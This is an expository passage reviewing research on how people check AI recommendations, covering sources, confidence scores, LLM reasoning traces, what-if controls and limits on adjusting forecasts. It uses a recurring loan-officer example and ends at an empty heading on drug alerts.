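A check is worth making if it costs less than the errors it prevents. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $1,000 on average, and the model is wrong once in ten applications. A check that catches every error then saves $100 per application. If the officer's time costs a dollar a minute, it is worth spending two minutes ($2) comparing the recorded income with the payslips, or even an hour ($60) redoing the whole assessment. If the model is wrong only once in a hundred applications, the check saves $10, so the two-minute comparison is still worthwhile but the hour is not. An officer who is behind on her work and doesn't personally bear the loss may skip even the two-minute comparison.

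Links to sources are one way to make AI answers easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from an invented language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones.

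Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, compared with consistent explanations or none. This evidence is weaker because the contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

A source helps only if it is relevant and somebody opens it. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people rarely clicked the links, and another in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements their sources did not support. Even a real source may take some reading, as Glassman found in her search about twins.

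### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help reviewers choose which recommendations to check, but it doesn't help them verify those recommendations. To be useful for that choice, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that recommendations given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. Suppose a model gives 70 loan applications a score of 90% and another 30 a score of 60%. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 63 + 18 = 81 decisions right. If she instead judges the 30 doubtful applications herself with 70% accuracy, her total rises to 84. If her accuracy on them is only 55%, her total falls to between 79 and 80. The score helps only where the reviewer has information that the model doesn't have, or has time to find it.

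In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the model's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones with similar scores. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which discusses this experiment, also cites evidence that language models often overstate their confidence when asked about it, particularly on specialist questions.

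A language model's wording also conveys confidence, which may be unrelated to accuracy. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the tone of AI-written reasoning by adding hedges such as "perhaps" or assurances such as "without doubt". Readers' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. The confident tone did not significantly change how much people agreed with the AI system's verdict or said they trusted it, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

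### Reading a language model's reasoning

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results on whether reasoning traces let people check answers with little effort. A trace seems well suited to this because it divides an answer into steps that a person can inspect one at a time.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined the right decision. The AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw the personality rating. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates either. They did see it for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI system lacked it. Participants made their own decision on each candidate before seeing the AI system's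 recommendation. One group then saw only the recommendation, another also saw short reasoning for it, and a third saw longer reasoning.

When participants had the extra rating, they agreed with 77.3% of the recommendations if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short version and 81.7% if they saw the long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one. The gains with reasoning may be smaller partly because accuracy was already higher, since the reasoning had modestly improved decisions when people and the AI system had the same information. But the reasoning also drew participants towards the AI system's answer, even though they knew exactly what information it was missing. Making a first decision did not prevent this, unlike in the third apartment experiment.

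The loan officer was in a similar position when she read the hospital letter, which the model could not use. A fluent paragraph about missed payments might have made her give the letter less weight.

Palod and colleagues tested people who had little besides the AI's output to judge it by. They gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation giving arguments for and against it. The last two columns below give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published percentages.

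| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their sensitivity was at least as high as that of people who saw a two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. These figures do not support the paper's conclusions that reasoning traces persuade people regardless of correctness and that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish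 right answers from wrong ones.

The two-sided explanation raised sensitivity without making people more willing to accept answers in general. It was also the best at getting them to reject wrong answers, though none of the displays made people good at the task. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could account for much of the difference between the displays.

In other experiments, researchers planted errors in the reasoning itself and asked people to find them. Park and colleagues showed 800 people one AI judgement each, along with its reasoning, on whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0% of readers reported an error. The figure was 66.3% when the reasoning included an invented detail, but only 39.4% when it left out an important premise or step. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still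 reported an error. Omissions were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six models. The missing payslip in the loan example is an error of this kind, and a trace that never mentioned the payslip could still read sensibly.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants, using output from GPT-5. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the clean versions. With a plan followed by its execution, the most popular format, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Participants picked a series of smaller questions as the best format for pinpointing errors, but with it they located 90.5% and raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

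These percentages are imprecise because each format received only about 50 judgements, divided between clean and flawed versions. A few answers could account for the gap in false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some clean and some flawed, so they could have spotted an altered step by remembering a clean version. The safer conclusion is that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors.

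More elaborate displays have not shown a clear advantage either. In *ReTrace* (2025), people correctly judged 17 of 18 answers using the raw trace, 16 using one interactive diagram of it, and 17 using another. The questions were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. However, readers in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found DeepSeek R1's raw traces more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. The argument about effort implies that a busy reviewer is less likely to check raw traces.

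### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the recommendation. The coefficients of a linear model are faithful by definition, because the model uses them to calculate its output. Feature importance for a complex model is an approximation, and may be a poor one. A language model's reasoning trace is text it generates before its answer, which may depend on things the trace doesn't mention. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes without the trace mentioning the hint.

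Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces were not faithful, and others in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Users may see something even further removed from how the model reached its answer, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show what appears to be a summary instead of the raw trace. In the hiring experiment, too, participants read an edited version of Gemini's reasoning.

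Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after DeepSeek R1 answered. When participants found a raw trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

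An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to find out. If she is checking the answer to a mathematics problem, she can test whether each written step is valid, regardless of whether the model relied on it. If she wants to know why the model refused a loan, an unfaithful explanation can mislead her even when every statement in it is true. For example, it might cite a low income, which she confirms from the payslips, when the customer's postcode was the deciding factor.

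## Letting the reviewer change the inputs

A loan officer who suspects that a customer's postcode decided the recommendation can check if the screen lets her enter a different postcode and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. Designers call this a what-if control. She sees the model's actual output, so she doesn't have to rely on a written explanation, which may not reflect how the model works. But she learns only how the model responds to the values she tries.

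### How a what-if control works

The reviewer changes a value, the model runs again, and the screen shows the old and new outputs. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that Google built mainly for people who develop models. In the paper's example, a neural network uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. It scores one person 0.336 out of 1, which means no. When the user changes the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991 and the prediction becomes yes.

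That one edit might mislead a user into concluding that larger capital gains always raise the score. The most similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had no capital gains. The network had learned to treat small gains, but not zero gains, as a sign of low income. The tool can reveal this by plotting the score across the whole range of an input, or by finding the most similar record that received the opposite prediction.

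The screen also has to show that the model has run again after an edit. Otherwise, when the decision stays the same, the user can't tell whether the input made no difference or the edit failed. In a design workshop for a university admissions tool, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*) found that a participant could not tell whether the tool had registered an edit. They added a loading animation and refreshed the decision after every edit, even if it stayed the same.

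Too much movement on the screen also causes problems. In an early version of the What-If Tool, changing the pass mark immediately rearranged a display of individual records. Users found the constant changes and the delay confusing, although designers usually consider this kind of live linking good practice. Wexler and colleagues replaced the display with summary tables and curves, which users much preferred. This finding concerns changes to the pass mark rather than edits to one person's record, but a loan officer would probably also find a changing score easier to follow if the rest of her screen stayed still.

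### Correcting a fact or testing a hypothetical

When the loan officer changed the customer's income from $2,400 to $3,500, she was correcting the record, so the new score of 57 became the model's score for this customer. If she then sets the number of missed payments to zero to see how much they affect the score, she is testing a hypothetical. The customer did miss those payments, so the bank should not treat the resulting score as a recommendation.

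Using the same field for both is risky. An officer who forgets to restore the missed payments leaves a false record that looks like a correction. An officer who wants to approve the loan could also keep adjusting the inputs until the score passes 60.

Giving reviewers a separate copy for hypotheticals keeps them from accidentally changing the actual record. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used this layout in experiments on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The defendant's actual profile stayed on the screen above an editable "what-if scenario profile". A bank could also guard against deliberate misuse by requiring a document, such as a payslip, before anyone changes the actual record.

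### What a slider reveals and where it misleads

Suppose the bank's model is linear:

score = 39 + 0.8 × income + 0.2 × savings − 4 × missed payments

Monthly income and savings are in hundreds of dollars. The customer has $1,000 in savings and three missed payments, so the score with the wrong income is 39 + 19.2 + 2 − 12 = 48.2. With the correct income it is 57.

The customer now needs three more points to pass. If the officer moved one slider at a time, the score would reach 60 with an income of $3,875 or savings of $2,500. It would be 69 with no missed payments, which shows how much the hospital letter matters.

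The slider changes one input and holds the others fixed, which can mislead the officer when inputs are correlated. For example, customers who earn more usually save more. Suppose each extra $100 of monthly income goes with an extra $200 of savings on average. Customers who earn $1,100 more a month then score 13.2 points higher on average, 8.8 for the income and 4.4 for the savings, but the income slider shows only the 8.8. That is the right answer for the missing payslip, because the savings figure in the file is already correct, but it is the wrong answer if the officer wants to know how a typical customer on $3,500 a month would score.

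Sometimes one input determines another. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for child welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The tool's sandbox page let screeners change up to four factors and see the new score. The model used both the child's age and a series of yes-or-no age bands, so a user could raise the age to ten and leave the child in the band for babies. The designers later merged such factors.

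Even a possible combination of inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues trained one model only on defendants aged 25 or over. Its predictions were correct for 68.4% of defendants in that age range but only 55.0% of younger ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer could move an ordinary age slider from 30 to 20 and see no sign that the predictions had become much less reliable.

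A slider also cannot show what would happen if somebody changed the customer's circumstances, unless the model represents causes. People with savings may repay more often because they are careful with money. A customer who learns that savings of $2,500 would be enough could borrow $1,500 from a relative, and the score would rise to 60. Lending to the customer would be no safer, and the new debt might make it riskier.

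The child welfare screeners feared a more serious version of this mistake, in which people would take the sandbox as advice on what to change in a family's life or as an account of what causes harm. They had reason to worry, because in earlier interviews screeners had asked for what-if explanations to learn what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. The model had learned only associations, so it could not be used to answer that question. One user noticed that missing birth dates for two parents substantially lowered the risk score. Deleting birth dates would obviously not make a child safer, but a screener could easily mistake a more plausible factor for a cause.

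In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) tried to solve these problems by building the what-if control on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. When the user changes a variable, the tool recalculates the variables that depend on it, except any that the user has set by hand. A meter shows how common the resulting combination is in the data.

They compared the graph with feature-importance charts in a study of 18 people without machine-learning expertise. Participants had to reach a target, such as a lower house price, with as few and as small changes as possible. They averaged 3.00 changes to variables that could not affect the result when using the graph, and 5.68 when using the charts. But the total number of changes did not fall significantly, and trust did not improve. The study left out the meter, and participants never had to judge whether a prediction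 was right. The method depends on experts drawing the arrows correctly, which may be harder for loan repayment than for a small dataset about houses.

### Learning how the model behaves

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better if they can change its inputs. They recruited 199 people online and showed them a linear model that sorted applicants to a master's program into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Two groups had interactive screens where they could edit an applicant's details and watch the decision. Two had static screens where they could only browse applicants. Within each pair, one group had a white-box screen, with a bar chart of how the applicant's details added up to the decision, and the other had a black-box screen without the chart. A control group saw only a list of the details the model used.

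Participants then answered 12 questions about the model, such as how it would classify an applicant or which of two changes would help an applicant more. Some questions hid the name of an input so that people could not assume, for instance, that better grades help. The table gives averages calculated from the published regression results.

| Screen | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
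| List only (control) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Letting people change the inputs added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes. Showing them the calculation added 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers. The published differences are larger, about two answers for changing the inputs and one for seeing the calculation, apparently because the comparison group included the control group. People who could edit the inputs but not see the calculation did better than people who could see it but not edit anything. None of the screens changed how much people trusted the model.

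The extra time may explain some of the improvement. If participants could still use the tool during the quiz, as the description of the timings suggests, those with interactive screens could also have looked up some answers by entering the values.

More importantly for a reviewer, quiz answers counted as correct if they matched what the model would do, so someone who perfectly understood a bad admissions model would have scored 12 out of 12. The experiment gives good evidence that what-if controls help people predict what a model will do, but it did not test whether they help people notice when the model is wrong.

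### Catching the model's errors

Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw static explanations, with colors showing which inputs pushed the prediction in each direction. Others could change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. Half the cases were of a kind missing from the model's training data, where the researchers hoped people would be better at catching its mistakes.

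The interactive version did not improve accuracy on any task or reduce overreliance, compared with the static one. On the pretrial task, participants who had it throughout accepted the most wrong predictions, although the difference from the static version was not statistically significant. Participants in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for everyone else.

Yet on the two tasks about defendants, people rated the model's help as more useful when it was interactive. A company that asked its staff which version they preferred would probably have chosen the interactive one, which was slower and did not improve accuracy.

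The interactive version may also have changed which facts people thought about. In a survey at the end, participants named the three inputs that had most influenced their predictions. On the pretrial task, people who had used the interactive version named age more often and previous convictions less often. On the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Race did correlate with reoffending in that dataset, so people were not necessarily misreading the data, but Liu and colleagues say a model in real use should not include race or gender. They treat the survey result as exploratory, and it is unclear whether the sliders caused it, because the interactive screens also showed numerical coefficients that the static ones left out.

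The controls may have failed to help partly because people did not know what to try. In a pilot study with 15 students, participants either ignored the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video demonstration and a reminder to use the controls, but accuracy still did not improve.

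Expertise in machine learning did not solve the problem in a study of bird photographs. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, to accept or reject a model's identification of a bird. The model was right half the time. Static explanations showed participants which parts of the photograph the model had matched to earlier examples. Interactive explanations also let them choose which squares of a seven-by-seven grid the model should use and see whether its answer changed.

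Over 1,400 decisions, participants were right 73.57% of the time with the interactive version and 72.68% with the static one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 59.39% of wrong identifications with the interactive version and 60.13% with the static one. Sensitivity calculated from these results was almost the same (d′ of 1.35 and 1.30).

What people did after probing the model depended heavily on whether its answer changed:

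| After the participant chose new squares | Right identifications accepted | Wrong identifications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept its answer | 90.80% | 52.55% |
| The model switched to a wrong answer | 75.21% | 62.11% |
| The model switched to the right answer | – | 65.43% |

People became more willing to accept the model's answer when it stayed the same and more willing to reject it when it changed, whether the original answer was right or wrong. This makes sense only to the extent that wrong answers change more often than right ones. A model that confuses two species because of a general weakness may repeat the mistake whichever part of the bird it examines, and a participant who has tested it will then be more confident in the wrong answer.

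Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the task gave participants little to improve, because most of the birds were in the center of the picture and clearly visible. Choosing which parts of the image the model uses might help more with cluttered scenes.

In a more recent experiment, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some had a dashboard with a what-if control and four other kinds of explanation, while others could get the same explanations through a chat. People relied too much on the model's predictions with either interface, and even more when language-model agents ran the chat.

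He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand how something works better than they do. That would fit the higher usefulness ratings in the experiments on defendants. But participants had five kinds of explanation at once, so the result does not show how much the what-if control contributed.

### Why understanding the model is not enough

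What-if controls are useful because a reviewer who explores how a model responds can notice when a response makes no sense. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who edited records one at a time and then plotted how the model responded to each input. One input that should have mattered made no difference for any record the researcher examined, because an unnoticed bug had kept it from reaching the model. In another case, students built a model to predict whether Boston police would search or frisk a person they had stopped, and found they could often flip the prediction by changing only which officer was involved.

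These are success stories from the tool's own designers, but they show what kind of error the control can expose. The researcher and the students were examining a whole model, they had time to try many records, and the fault was visible in how the model responded to an input.

The loan officer's problem is different. Her income slider raises the score by 0.8 points for every $100. That is reasonable, so she has no reason to suspect that a payslip is missing. No slider represents the letter about the hospital stay. She can learn exactly how the model works and still miss both problems unless she reads the file. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's prices were no better at correcting them.

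The usefulness of a sandbox also depends on how much time the reviewer has. The Colorado screeners spend five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over its details. When 13 of them tried the tool on realistic reports, they marked the sandbox as helpful in 16.4% of their case analyses, compared with 91.8% for a list of how much each factor had contributed to the score. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the sandbox helps only someone who already has a specific question. They did not measure whether either display improved decisions. Screeners did think the sandbox could be useful in supervision, for examining the model's predictions and their colleagues' decisions afterwards. Such a review is closer to the conditions in which the researcher and the students found faults.

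What-if controls might still help during a review if they showed the officer which facts to check. Before she corrected the income, the customer was 11.8 points short of the pass mark. An error of $1,475 in monthly income would have been enough to change the recommendation, but it would have taken an error of $5,900 in savings. If she had time to check only one figure, income was the better choice, and checking it would have led her to the missing payslip. The experiments above did not test this use, since they gave people the controls and left them to decide what to try.

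## Letting the reviewer adjust or replace the recommendation

Even with the correct income, the loan score was 57, three points below the pass mark. The model had no input for the hospital letter, so the officer could act on it only by changing the recommendation itself.

### Ways to change a recommendation

A screen can let her do this in several ways:

- **Accept or reject:** she takes the recommendation or refuses it.
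- **Free adjustment:** she can move the score, or a recommended amount, to any value.
- **Limited adjustment:** she can move it only so far, for example by 5 points.
- **A quota:** she can replace a fixed number of recommendations, for example ten a month, with anything she likes.
- **A stated reason:** she can override any recommendation, but has to write or select a reason.
- **A second approver:** her override takes effect only if a supervisor agrees.

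These rules would have led to different decisions on the loan. With the wrong income on file, the score was 48, so an officer who could add at most 10 points would have had to refuse it. Once she had corrected the income, a limit of 5 points would have let her approve the loan, but a limit of 2 would not. Under a quota, the decision would have depended on how many overrides she had already used that month.

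If a reviewer can change the model's number by at most 5 points, the result can be at most 5 points closer to the truth or further from it. The limit therefore restricts good and bad corrections equally. Whether it helps depends mainly on whether reviewers have information that the model lacks.

### Experiments with adjustable forecasts

The best-known evidence on limits on adjustment comes from three experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student, such as favorite subject and family background. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

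Most participants had to make a single choice in advance about whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The groups differed in what they could change if they chose the model. The second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and varied the limit on changes to the model's forecasts.

| Experiment | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
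| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 1 | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In both experiments, every group that could change the model's forecasts was more accurate on average than the group that could not. The first experiment also had a group that did not choose whether to use the model, but saw each of its forecasts and could use them freely. This group moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 for people who chose to use the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. They too were more accurate than the group that could not make changes.

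The third experiment tested whether people would keep using the model after seeing it make mistakes. The 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round.

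People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and those with a limit on their adjustments were as satisfied as those without one. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make adjustments chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this difference may be because the people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how well they would have done.

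### Why accuracy rose

The adjustments themselves did not improve the forecasts. In the first round of the third experiment, where nobody could choose a method, people who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than people who used the model unchanged. People who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model. This is unsurprising because participants had no information about the students that the model lacked.

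Accuracy rose in the first two experiments because more people used the model. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, replicated the finding and published enough detail to show the arithmetic. Students at a German university forecast share prices and could rely on a "forecasting computer" instead of their own judgment. When they could not change its forecasts, 23 of 52 chose it. When they could change them by up to €5, 36 of 52 did. The average error in each group, with the errors of people who used their own forecasts worked out from the published averages, was:

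no changes allowed: (23 × €13.40 + 29 × €18.38) / 52 = €16.2

changes of up to €5: (36 × €13.52 + 16 × €18.81) / 52 = €15.1

The first figure in each bracket is for people who chose the computer. Among them, those who could adjust its forecasts had an average error 12 cents higher than those who could not. But 13 more people chose the computer over their own forecasts when they could adjust it. Their own forecasts were about €5 worse, so giving them up mattered far more than the 12-cent difference.

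If all 52 people had used the computer's forecasts unchanged, their average error would have been about €13.40. Letting people adjust the forecasts was therefore better than letting them ignore the computer, but worse than requiring them to follow it. A bank whose officers already see and generally follow the model's recommendations has much less to gain from letting officers adjust them.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the student forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, who chose between recommendations from the statistical model and from another person. They selected recommendations that were almost identical, so greater use of the algorithm could not improve accuracy. Some participants had to submit the recommendation as it was, while others could adjust it freely. Being able to adjust raised the share of choices in favor of the algorithm from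 66% to 73%, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants were also slightly worse at correcting the recommendations with the largest errors. They adjusted 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they made a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. The largest errors probably concerned students whose results were unusual given their profiles, and participants had only the profiles to judge by.

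Limiting how far people can adjust the recommendation reduces the damage in such cases. In the second round of the third Dietvorst experiment, people who chose limited adjustment had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. These people picked their own methods, so the differences might arise because careful forecasters preferred one method over another. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and the groups offered the limited version were also more accurate overall.

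### Why the size of the limit hardly mattered

Cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 made almost no difference to how many people chose the model. On average, participants used only part of the adjustment allowed, moving forecasts by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5 and 1.3 when it was 2. If they had been trying to correct errors of a particular size, those with the tightest limit should have used all of it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared little about how much they had.

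People want to be able to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment with 2,014 participants, allowing adjustments of up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

The finding may not apply to a reviewer with a specific objection. Participants decided whether to use the model before they saw any of its forecasts, and they had no evidence about a particular case, such as a hospital letter. A loan officer who has such a letter, but can raise the applicant's score only to 59 when the pass mark is 60, will care a great deal about the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues also did not test limits smaller than 2 percentiles, so people might still reject a limit that makes their control meaningless.

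Limiting how many forecasts people can change has worked less consistently than limiting the size of each change. In another experiment, reported in a working version of the 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Letting people change 10 of 20 forecasts by any amount raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing. Those in the group who chose the model moved the ten forecasts they could change by an average of 4.2 ranks, about as much as the model's average error of 4.3. People who could move every forecast by up to 5 ranks moved them by an average of only 1.8.

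A quota is meant to make reviewers save their overrides for the worst recommendations. That works only if they can identify those recommendations, and people in most of these experiments could not.

### Later replications

Other researchers have confirmed that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found this in a task involving share prices, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found it in a preregistered study of 280 people with a different prediction task. The 2025 study also tested whether showing people how the model worked would make them more willing to use it, and found no significant effect.

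Control over the result seems to matter more than control over how the model reaches it. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide, once, how much weight the forecasting computer should give to market sentiment. Of this group, 58% chose the computer, compared with 44% of those who had no influence. With only about 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but a real effect can't be ruled out either.

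Letting people adjust a recommendation is meant to overcome their reluctance to use an algorithm, but studies differ on how strong that reluctance is. In the Swiss experiment, people chose the algorithm two-thirds of the time even when they could not adjust it. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) found very limited algorithm aversion in two forecasting experiments, although participants were more likely to notice when a human performed better than when an algorithm did. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An organization should therefore find out whether its reviewers are ignoring the model before it adds a control meant to prevent that.

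### Forecasters and shop managers

People at work often have information that the model lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust the software's predictions of demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic.

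A likely reason is that forecasters made large changes when they had definite news. If a supermarket is about to run a promotion, or a big customer has cancelled an order, the past sales in the model will not show it. A 2% change is more likely to reflect a hunch or a feeling that the forecaster ought to do something.

The limits used in the laboratory would have blocked these companies' useful adjustments and allowed the harmful ones. A better control might discourage small changes and permit large ones that are backed by evidence. In the working version of their paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that such companies could allow a limited number of changes of any size, which would leave room for important adjustments and discourage unnecessary ones.

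Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. Their overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from established or declining products. This may be because a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, so a merchant who talks to customers may know more. The merchant probably has little to add for a part that has sold steadily for years.

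### Child welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe what professionals do when a fault makes a model's output wrong. Researchers rarely get this chance, since nobody would deliberately show false scores to people making serious decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child welfare hotline, whose screeners, like those in Colorado, decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score similar to Colorado's, from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

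For some time, the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so the screen showed scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced, usually slightly but sometimes greatly. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Screeners' decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. When a report should have been marked for mandatory investigation, screeners were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

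Screeners were less consistent when the score was too high. They closed 34% of all reports the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. When lower scores overstated the risk, there was no clear sign that screeners corrected them.

The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the reports that the recalculated scores would have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before the tool arrived. Investigations also became slightly more likely to end with the family receiving services. The county introduced the score and the need for a supervisor's approval together, so it is unclear how much of the change came from each.

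The recalculated score is only another prediction, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The results of investigations give some independent support. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. There are no investigation results for reports that screeners closed.

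The screeners had information that the faulty score did not reflect. They had heard the call and could open the government records that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may never have realized a score was wrong, since judging the case from the call and the records would have been enough to lead them to a different decision.

The screen showed no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have given screeners a convenient summary to trust instead of the original records. They could not test this, or whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

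### Drug alerts and stated reasons

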